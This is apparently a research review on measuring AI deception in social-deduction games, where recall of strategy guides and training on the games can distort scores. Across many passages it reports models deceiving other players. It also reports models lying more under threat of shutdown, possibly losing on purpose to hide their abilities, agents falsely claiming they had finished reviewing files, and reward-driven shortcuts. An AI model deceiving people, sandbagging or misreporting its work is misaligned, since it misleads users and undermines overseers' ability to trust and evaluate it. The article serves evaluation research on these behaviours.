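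### Cicero and its human teachers

Prompts reveal little about a model's training data. Cicero is a useful case because we know Meta trained it on records of human games. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether its success came from tactics or communication.

Researchers ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and Cicero won 20. People entered their planned orders before each round of negotiation, and the software recorded Cicero's plans. If a player then switched to an order that someone had suggested, the researchers counted it as persuasion. If a player promised a move and did something else, the researchers counted it as a broken commitment.

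| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that worked | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were false alarms. People suspected Cicero more than it seems to have deserved, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people.

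Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which every player was a copy of Cicero and three of the players could send messages. The most useful kind of messaging added 0.2 supply centres, which could easily be chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Duffy and colleagues' results also suggest that talk and tactics are separate skills. The model o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when no player could send messages, but by only 0.65 points when players could, a gap well within chance.

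Training on human negotiations did not make Cicero as persuasive as the people it played, so exposure to a game doesn't guarantee skill at every part of it. Cicero's low rate of broken commitments is weaker evidence about its ability to deceive, because Meta had trained it to be honest and it wrote its messages to match the moves it was planning. There was also no version of Cicero trained without the human games for comparison. Still, judging deception by wins would have made Cicero seem a far better deceiver than its human opponents.

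### Training on transcripts and on wins

He, Li and colleagues tested the same models before and after training on games that reward deception, a comparison that is missing for Cicero. They trained Qwen3 models on Werewolf, Undercover and Insider, and tested them on those games and on Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon. In Insider, players guess a word by asking questions, then look for the player who knew it all along.

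Training began with imitation. The models learned from the winners' turns in 292 games played by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model took one seat on a team against Gemma-3-27B and learned from whether its side won. It played every deal eight times, and all its turns in a game received the same credit:

Credit = (result − average of the eight results) ÷ standard deviation of the eight results

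If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a model that wins two of the eight games gets a credit of about +1.7 for every turn in the games it won and −0.6 for every turn in the games it lost. Training makes turns with positive credit more likely. The formula doesn't identify which remark won the game, so the model can also pick up habits that happened to accompany wins.

These are the win rates against Gemma-3-27B, from 360 games per figure:

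| Model | Trained games | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained but with a playbook | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, after imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 29.2% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after reinforcement learning | 80.8% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 42.2% | 45.8% |
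| Qwen3-32B, after reinforcement learning | 82.2% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.4% | 56.1% |

The imitation stage comes close to a direct test of strategy contamination in deception games. The researchers knew which transcripts the model had trained on, and they tested it on new matches. Qwen3-4B gained 23 points in the games that the transcripts covered and only one point in the others. If it had mainly learned to answer in the right format, it should have improved in the other games too. Forum threads would probably have a weaker effect on a commercial model, which trains on them along with an enormous amount of other text, so the 23 points are not an estimate of how much such models gain from the web.

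Playbooks helped less than training. GPT-5 wrote a playbook for each game after reading records of the untrained Qwen3-4B's play. The playbooks added eight points in the first three games and four in the others, though the four-point gain could be due to chance.

Training a model by rewarding wins doesn't always work. Zhang and colleagues rewarded a single player for its side's result in several hidden-role games, and progress was erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88, where 1 means winning every game, and then fell to 0.38. When they trained separate models for four roles in Avalon, only the Assassin improved steadily. The Assassin can win at the end by naming Merlin, and the trained model learned to give short, agreeable answers during the game and concentrate on that final guess, so it won more often without getting better at conversation.

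Rewards for specific skills worked better. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version of the game, the researchers trained models playing the Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and tries to protect them, to draw votes towards an innocent player. Success rates rose by 2 to 29 points, depending on the model. When Zhang and colleagues trained a whole side in six-player Werewolf with rewards for identifying roles and swaying votes, its win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. The studies by He, Li and their colleagues may have succeeded with rewards for wins alone because their models had first imitated strong players, but neither tested this.

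### What carried over to other games

He, Li and colleagues did not train Qwen3-4B on Spyfall, Resistance or Chameleon, so its improvement in those games must come from learning something more general than how to play the games it trained on. In the untrained games that involve voting, honest players cast 64% of their votes for a hidden opponent after reinforcement learning, up from 47% after imitation. That improvement could come from better reasoning about who is lying, or from a simple habit such as joining a teammate's accusation. Qwen3's pretraining data also probably included descriptions of all six games, so the untrained games were not necessarily new to it.

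The improvement was also less reliable than the table suggests. The 54.4% came from the best point in the main run, which the researchers chose using results from these same games. A second run with the same method scored 38.1% after the same amount of training, slightly below the imitation model. Ten further runs, which used half as many games per training step, averaged 45.8%, a gain of about six points. With longer training, the main model's score rose to 85.6% in the games it was trained on and fell to 44.7% in the others. Playing as the Spies in Resistance, it stopped sabotaging many of the missions it joined and won 27 of 60 games instead of 52.

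Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model to deceive Gemma-3-27B rather than opponents in general. Against Gemma, training raised the hidden side's win rate across the six games from 51.9% to 74.4%. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had never played in training, the hidden side's win rate was 37.5% both before and after. The honest side's win rate rose by about 16 percentage points against both opponents.

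It may have done this partly by copying. After 120 training steps, 45% of the hidden players' speeches were near-copies of something an opponent had already said, compared with 2% after imitation. In one game, the Chameleon repeated one Citizen's clue, "wool", and then another Citizen's accusation of an innocent player. Everyone voted for the innocent player, and the Chameleon won without showing any sign of having worked out the secret word.

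Reinforcement learning also changed how the models lied. Hidden players accused someone they knew to be innocent in 34% of their speeches, up from 22% before it. Excluding Undercover, plainly false statements about the game fell from 13% to 8%. An accusation is harder to disprove than a false claim about a vote or an inspection, which would explain why it helped them win. The same shift appeared outside the games, in a test where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a product defect. Outright falsehoods fell from 47% of conversations after imitation training to 31% at the end of the longer training, while partial lies rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations barely changed. Training on games can therefore affect a model's tendency to deceive elsewhere, even when its skill at deceiving doesn't carry over to a new opponent.

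An improvement in an untrained deception game may have nothing to do with deception. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, trained small models on single games, including tic-tac-toe and Who's the Spy, which is another name for Undercover. These are the scores in Who's the Spy:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 25 |
| Who's the Spy | 33 | 37 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 21 | 33 |

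Training on tic-tac-toe, which can't teach a model how to lie, produced more than half of the gain from training on Who's the Spy itself. The models, especially the smaller one, which had rarely succeeded before, probably became better at following rules and choosing valid actions. Training on Who's the Spy did not improve either model's tic-tac-toe.

### Scores after a model has trained on the game

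He, Li and colleagues' untrained models provide something close to the reference player that most relabelling experiments lack: the same model without the extra exposure. For Qwen3-1.7B, the comparison formula for relabelled games gives:

(80.8 − 36.7) − (29.2 − 19.7) = 44.1 − 9.5 = 34.6 points

By the same calculation, training raised Qwen3-4B's scores about 32 points more in the games it practised than in similar ones, and Qwen3-32B's about 30 points more. This difference may not all be due to recall, because the models may also have learned to reason in ways that help only in the games they practised.

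That is enough to put Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, 16 points ahead of GPT-5-mini in the trained games, although it trails by 19 points in the others. The three Qwen3 models all score between 80% and 83% in the trained games, so those games no longer separate them, even though the smallest is much weaker than the other two in the untrained games.

Outside testers rarely have access to a version of a commercial model from before such training. Searching its training data for strategy guides wouldn't help either, because a model that learns from its own matches can pick up a strategy nobody has written down. SOCIALGYM's code is public, and its designers suggest using it for training as well as testing. A developer could therefore raise a model's Werewolf score simply by using the game to teach general social skills.

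Match records may still show signs that a model trained on the game. He, Li and colleagues replaced the players' names in each speech with a placeholder and checked whether the model had said nearly the same thing in a different deal. In the games used for training, the share of speeches with such a match rose from 9% after imitation to 18% after the longest training, with stock lines such as "I'm leaning toward [name]". In the other games, it stayed below 2%. Testers could run the same check on any model whose matches they can read, though it would miss a model that had memorised a strategy but worded it differently each time.

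## What a deception score from a familiar game shows

Suppose a language model wins 65% of its games as a Werewolf, up from 50% for the previous model. People might cite these figures as evidence that the model lies well in Werewolf, that it could deceive people in unfamiliar settings, that it tends to deceive without being told to, or that newer models are becoming better deceivers. Recall affects some of these claims much more than others.

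### Lying well in the same game

Recall does the least damage to the claim that the model lies well in Werewolf, because a memorised bluff works as well as an original one when the model plays the same game again. The score can still be misleading if the opponents are models that learned from the same strategy guides as the model being tested, because a bluff that fools players who follow the usual advice may not fool people who don't.

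A bigger problem is that the score may not measure lying. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with copies of Llama 3.2. The impostors won more often than the crew but seldom told outright lies. They mostly gave vague or hedged answers, especially under pressure, and this rarely helped them win. The amount of talk also made little difference. The crew's chances depended far more on the number of impostors and how often the crew voted somebody out. Anyone who saw only the win rates could mistake an advantage built into the rules for skill at lying.

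To support the claim, researchers need to know how often listeners believed the model's lies. They also need to test the model against several opponents, since the training by He and colleagues improved a model's deception only against the opponent it had practiced with.

### Deception from a script

One objection to worrying about recall is that recalled deception is still deception. A swindler can take a victim's money by reading from a script without understanding why it works. A model could repeat the script to far more people than a human swindler could, so it might do a lot of harm even if few of them believed it.

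The objection is right about harm. It is a good reason to take a high Werewolf score seriously as evidence about Werewolf, and to worry about familiar scams, such as a caller pretending to be from the victim's bank. But it gives no reason to think the model could deceive people in a situation for which it has no script.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish conditioned deception from tactical deception. Their example of conditioned deception is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may have learned only that whining opens doors. Tactical deception, such as a bluff in poker, is an action chosen for its effect on what somebody else believes. To tell the two apart, they suggest watching the dog when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably repeating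 a learned response.

Recall and conditioned deception can overlap, because a player can take a bluff from a guide and use it only when it suits the listener. Researchers could still apply the test to Werewolf by stopping a match just before a Werewolf speaks and preparing two versions of the discussion so far. In one, a player says they trust the Werewolf because of its vote yesterday. In the other, the same player points out that the Werewolf has given two different reasons for that vote. A model that reasons about its listeners should change its story, while one that is reciting may offer the same defence both times. The accusation would have to be unusual, since guides already cover the common ones.

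### Deceiving in unfamiliar settings

Recall is most misleading when a Werewolf score is used to predict deception in a setting without strategy guides, because the model may have earned the score partly by recalling advice that it won't have there. Relabelled games, rule variants and purpose-built games can provide better evidence, as long as researchers include a reference player.

One purpose-built game is not enough, because unfamiliarity is a matter of degree. A model that knows many scams could adapt them to many new games, as Gemini may have done with its "alliance bank" in So Long Sucker. It would be a dangerous deceiver in those games even if it never invented a scam. Researchers could estimate how widely its known scams apply by testing it on several new games that reward different kinds of lies.

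A new setting may also require deception without words. *Lies We Can See* put Among Us into Minecraft, where impostors can pretend to do tasks, stalk a victim or run from a body. The models that won as impostors differed from those that lost most clearly in how well they imitated an ordinary crew member's behaviour, a skill that a text-only game of Werewolf would not test.

### Scores that are too low

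A score can also understate how well a model lies if the model can't find other players to deceive. In the Minecraft version of Among Us, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B each won 40% of their games as impostors when the software gave them a full map with the other players' last known positions. With only a first-person view, each played five games and killed nobody. GPT-4.1-mini won none of them, and Qwen won one because time ran out.

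Prompts can have a similar effect. Duffy and colleagues found that their Diplomacy models wasted fewer turns when given more forceful instructions. A model can also score lower because it recalls rules from another version of Werewolf. A short quiz on the rules before the match would catch some of these errors.

A model may also be reluctant to lie. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of *Among Us* partly because other tests usually force a model into a deceptive role or put it under pressure. In their conference slides, they call it "surprisingly hard" to get language models to deceive. Milkowski and Weninger think their impostors hedged because the models had been trained to be truthful but also had a game to win.

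A model that hedges instead of lying may be playing well, since a vague alibi is hard to disprove. Researchers could test this by telling the model in some matches that it is allowed to lie. If it then told more lies and the other players believed them, the original score understated its ability to deceive. If the other players saw through the extra lies, hedging was probably the better choice.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also say that a model might lose on purpose to hide its ability. They suggest checking for this by training the model to win. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't deceive, especially if the testers tried only one prompt.

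### Deceiving without being told to

Werewolf assigns the deceptive role, so its scores provide almost no evidence of a model's propensity to deceive. Recall could also raise or lower the number of lies the model tells. A model that recognises Werewolf may lie more because players expect lies, or less because its training data included advice to tell the truth until a lie is necessary. To measure propensity, researchers need a test in which the model can either deceive or be honest.

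Four Bridges, a game in which one agent knows which of four rooms carries a points penalty, has no earlier players whose advice a model could recall. Across eight recent models, Casey and colleagues classified the informed agent's behaviour as deceptive in 73% of 392 runs. They classified only one run as deceptive because of a false statement about a room or about what the agent knew. More often, the agent kept quiet or suggested that somebody else take the bad room. Claude Opus 5 made that suggestion in 90% of its runs.

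When one extra sentence told all the agents that one of them knew the bad room, but not which one, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception fell from 90% to 0% and Claude Opus 5's fell from 100% to 18%. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived at high rates. The number of runs classified as deceptive because of false statements rose from 1 to 42, nearly all because the informed agent denied knowing anything when asked. The researchers suspect that direct questions forced the agents to choose between telling the truth and lying outright. A rate of unprompted deception therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, even in a game that nobody has written about.

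Researchers have also documented false statements by agents doing ordinary work. Casey and colleagues cite a study in which agents asked to review a set of files skipped some of them in most runs, and usually claimed to have finished or hid that they had skipped files.

### The magic circle

A model may lie in a game because it is a game. Olson and colleagues describe this with the term "magic circle", which they trace to the historian Johan Huizinga. Inside the circle, the rules of the game replace ordinary social obligations, so a poker player can bluff friends without being dishonest. Olson and colleagues argue that models recognise such settings and behave in ways that do not carry over to real use.

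The effect of a game setting on a model's willingness to lie is a separate problem from contamination. Removing every strategy guide from the training data would not stop a model from lying in a new game whose rules allow it. LieCraft had no strategy guides, yet the tested models' willingness to deceive varied widely with the story around the rules. Conversely, a model could recall a Werewolf tactic and use it in a business negotiation that nobody had presented as a game.

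There is some evidence that agents lie more when they have permission to. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a sustainability game said they would do next with what they then did. The two differed 44% of the time when the agents had no permission to lie and 65% when they did. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another. The 44% probably overestimates lying, because an agent can declare a plan honestly and then change its mind. But changes of mind affect both figures, so they don't obviously explain the increase.

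Calling something a game is evidently not enough to make every model lie. *Lying to Win* (2026) tested three models in a guessing game and found no deception when only winning or losing was at stake. When the researchers threatened the models with shutdown, Qwen-3-235B deceived in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o still never did. But people normally answer truthfully in guessing games and expect lies in Werewolf, so the result doesn't rule out a stronger effect in Werewolf.

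Tests outside games can have the same problem. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security breach and has to answer the president's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed the scenario. When they asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

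According to Smith and colleagues, xAI's risk management framework uses MASK, a role-play test of honesty rather than a social deduction game. We can't infer from this how much other developers rely on social deduction games in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

Real work can also resemble a game. Casey and colleagues point out that many deployed agents, like the informed agent in Four Bridges, have a goal and private information that the other side lacks. They accept that a model may take deception less seriously when it thinks it is playing. But a model that negotiates prices for a company might treat that as a game too, so this explanation for deception is not completely reassuring.

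The magic circle, the game setting in which lying is acceptable, mainly matters for judging a model's willingness to deceive. If listeners believe a model's false alibi, the model has shown some skill at deceiving them, whether or not it treated the lie as allowed by the rules.

### Lie detectors inside Among Us

If deception in a game had nothing in common with dishonesty elsewhere, a lie detector trained on other material should fail in the game. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested this with Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft. They recorded 5,120 numbers from the middle of the network as the model processed text, and trained a simple detector that gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

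score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀ + b

Each x is one of the recorded numbers, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. A higher score means the text is more likely to be deceptive. The weights came from contrasting examples of honesty and dishonesty, none of them from Among Us.

The detector worked well in the game. Its reported accuracy is the chance that it scores a random deceptive example higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception in general, which also covers misleading actions and true statements meant to mislead.

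But the detector may have responded to the impostor role more than to the deception. The prompt tells impostors their role, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that a detector could react to words such as "impostor". Actions could also reveal the role, since about 77% of them involved no speech and only impostors can kill, fake tasks or use vents. Crew members almost never lied, so a detector that recognised impostors would score well without recognising any lies. However, the researchers report scores above 0.95 on the deceptive statement alone, which makes the actions a less likely explanation. A stricter test would compare impostors' lies with true statements by the same impostors.

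The detectors also don't separate recall from reasoning. A detector might flag a false alibi whether the model took it from a guide or worked it out for itself. The detectors don't show that the model would deceive unprompted, either. In one of the training sets, the model was instructed to pretend to be dishonest, and Among Us assigns a dishonest role, so a detector that works in both may recognise only deception that somebody has asked for. Smith and colleagues warn that it might not recognise a model that deceives people for reasons of its own.

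Other researchers had used questions outside games to develop methods that make a model more honest, and Casey and colleagues also tested these methods in the game Four Bridges. With no intervention, Qwen3.6-27B deceived the other agents in 86% of its runs. When Casey and colleagues added an "honesty" direction to the model's internal numbers at full strength, the model deceived the other agents in none of 49 runs. A version trained to be honest deceived them in 6% of its runs. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had less success when they tried to steer impostors in Among Us with a different technique. The impostors either carried on as before or began to produce nonsense.

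These results are evidence that behaviour in games is related to honesty elsewhere. But they come from one model and one game, and a method could make a model more honest in both settings even if how often it deceives in one doesn't predict how often it deceives in the other.

### Strategic silence

*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) used a game with no deceptive role. Four copies of GPT-5.4 gathered food and water for a shared settlement over ten rounds. The prompt never mentioned deception, honesty or strategy. Each agent could see only its own region, so the others depended on its reports.

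Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis, describes the method in full. Before sending any messages, each agent wrote a private plan. A program compared the messages with what that agent had personally seen, and another model judged whether the plan had included the deception. In one set of games, every agent wanted the settlement to survive. In another, every agent wanted to finish with the most resources. A third set mixed the goals. Each set had 50 games:

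| Goals | Messages classed as deceptive | Turns with planned deception | Turns with unplanned deception | Planned turns with no deceptive message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival for all | 28.65% | 4.75% | 20.10% | 61.1% |
| Mixed | 19.31% | 10.15% | 12.20% | 85.2% |
| Most resources | 21.65% | 24.65% | 6.15% | 92.9% |

The highest rate of deceptive messages, 28.65%, came from agents that all had the same goal. This is not a rate of deliberate lies, because passing on a teammate's true report about a region the agent had never visited counted as fabrication. The agents' plans seldom mentioned misleading anyone, and Shi interprets most of their false reports as confabulation, meaning that the model fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible details. Confabulation is a problem for anyone who relies on the reports, but it is different from bluffing in Werewolf.

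The competing agents provide better evidence of unprompted deception. They planned to deceive in about a quarter of their turns, nearly always by withholding information rather than lying. Whether keeping quiet about a food supply was deceptive depends on what the other agents expected, because nobody had to report anything.

No strategy guide to this simulation existed, so recall of specific advice can't explain the results, but the game framing might. The agents knew that survivors would be ranked by their gold, and one goal in the mixed games referred to the "end of game". The study therefore supports the claim that GPT-5.4 withholds information without an assigned deceptive role, but not the claim that it would do so in a setting that doesn't resemble a game. The study also tested only one model, at a low reasoning setting.

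### Whether newer models are better deceivers

Comparing models over time is also harder because newer models may have trained on more material about the game, including researchers' own match records and papers. A newer model could get better at Werewolf by learning from this material without getting better at deceiving people elsewhere.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso compared 18 models over 2,054 games of Among Us in 2025. They gave each model one Elo rating as an impostor and another as a crew member. After each game, an impostor's rating changed as follows:

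New rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected chance of winning depends on the gap between the impostor's rating and the crew's average. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher impostor ratings than the other models but similar crew ratings. The researchers took this as a sign that progress in AI was improving deception more than detection.

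Recall alone doesn't explain the pattern very well, since guides to Among Us give advice to both sides. The scoring may explain part of it. An impostor wins or loses with one partner, while a crew member wins or loses with four teammates, often different models. A model that is good at detecting impostors can still lose because of its teammates, so crew ratings would differ less than impostor ratings even if the models varied as much in detection as in deception. The crew can also win by finishing its tasks without catching anyone.

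A fairer comparison over time would use the same opponents for both models and add a game that somebody wrote after both had finished training. In the example at the start, the win rate as a Werewolf rose from 50% to 65%. Suppose that in the new game it rose from 40% to 47%. The extra gain in the familiar game is:

(65 − 50) − (47 − 40) = 15 − 7 = 8 points

The 7 points are the better evidence that the newer model is more skilled at deception in general. The other 8 could come from recall or chance, or the new game could depend more on luck and so reward skill less.

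None of this would show that newer models deceive more often, because that would require giving older and newer models the same test. In Four Bridges, the strongest Claude and GPT models were no more honest than weaker ones of the same generation. Claude Sonnet 5 behaved deceptively in 59% of runs, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 did so in all of them.

### What to report

Anyone who publishes a deception score should name the game and give the exact rules, because "Werewolf" has many versions. They should also publish the full prompt, including any strategy advice and any permission to lie, and describe the software used to send game information to the model.

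Shi recommends reporting whether the players have to make announcements, whether the prompt states the payoffs, and whether it asks for deception. In an earlier experiment with compulsory announcements and explicit payoffs, Shi classed more than 96% of the deception in some games as planned. In the settlement games with a shared goal, agents planned to deceive in fewer than 5% of their turns. The games differed in too many ways to identify the cause of this difference, but a reader who saw only one figure could badly misjudge the model.

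The controls matter as much as the main score. Readers need to know who the model's opponents were, how many matches it played, how a reference player did, and whether the model played a relabelled game, a rule variant or a new game. Developers should disclose whether they trained the model on the game itself, on match records or on strategy guides.

To use invented figures, a tester might write that a model won 65% of 400 games as a Werewolf under Game Arena's rules, 58% when the roles were renamed as bank employees, and 47% in a new hidden-role game, always against the same opponent. The tester could add that listeners believed 40% of the model's false statements in Werewolf and 25% in the new game. The tester could also note that the prompt told the model to win but didn't mention lying, and that the developer had trained it on public match records but had not let it practise. If the developer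 won't say what the model trained on, the tester should report that too.
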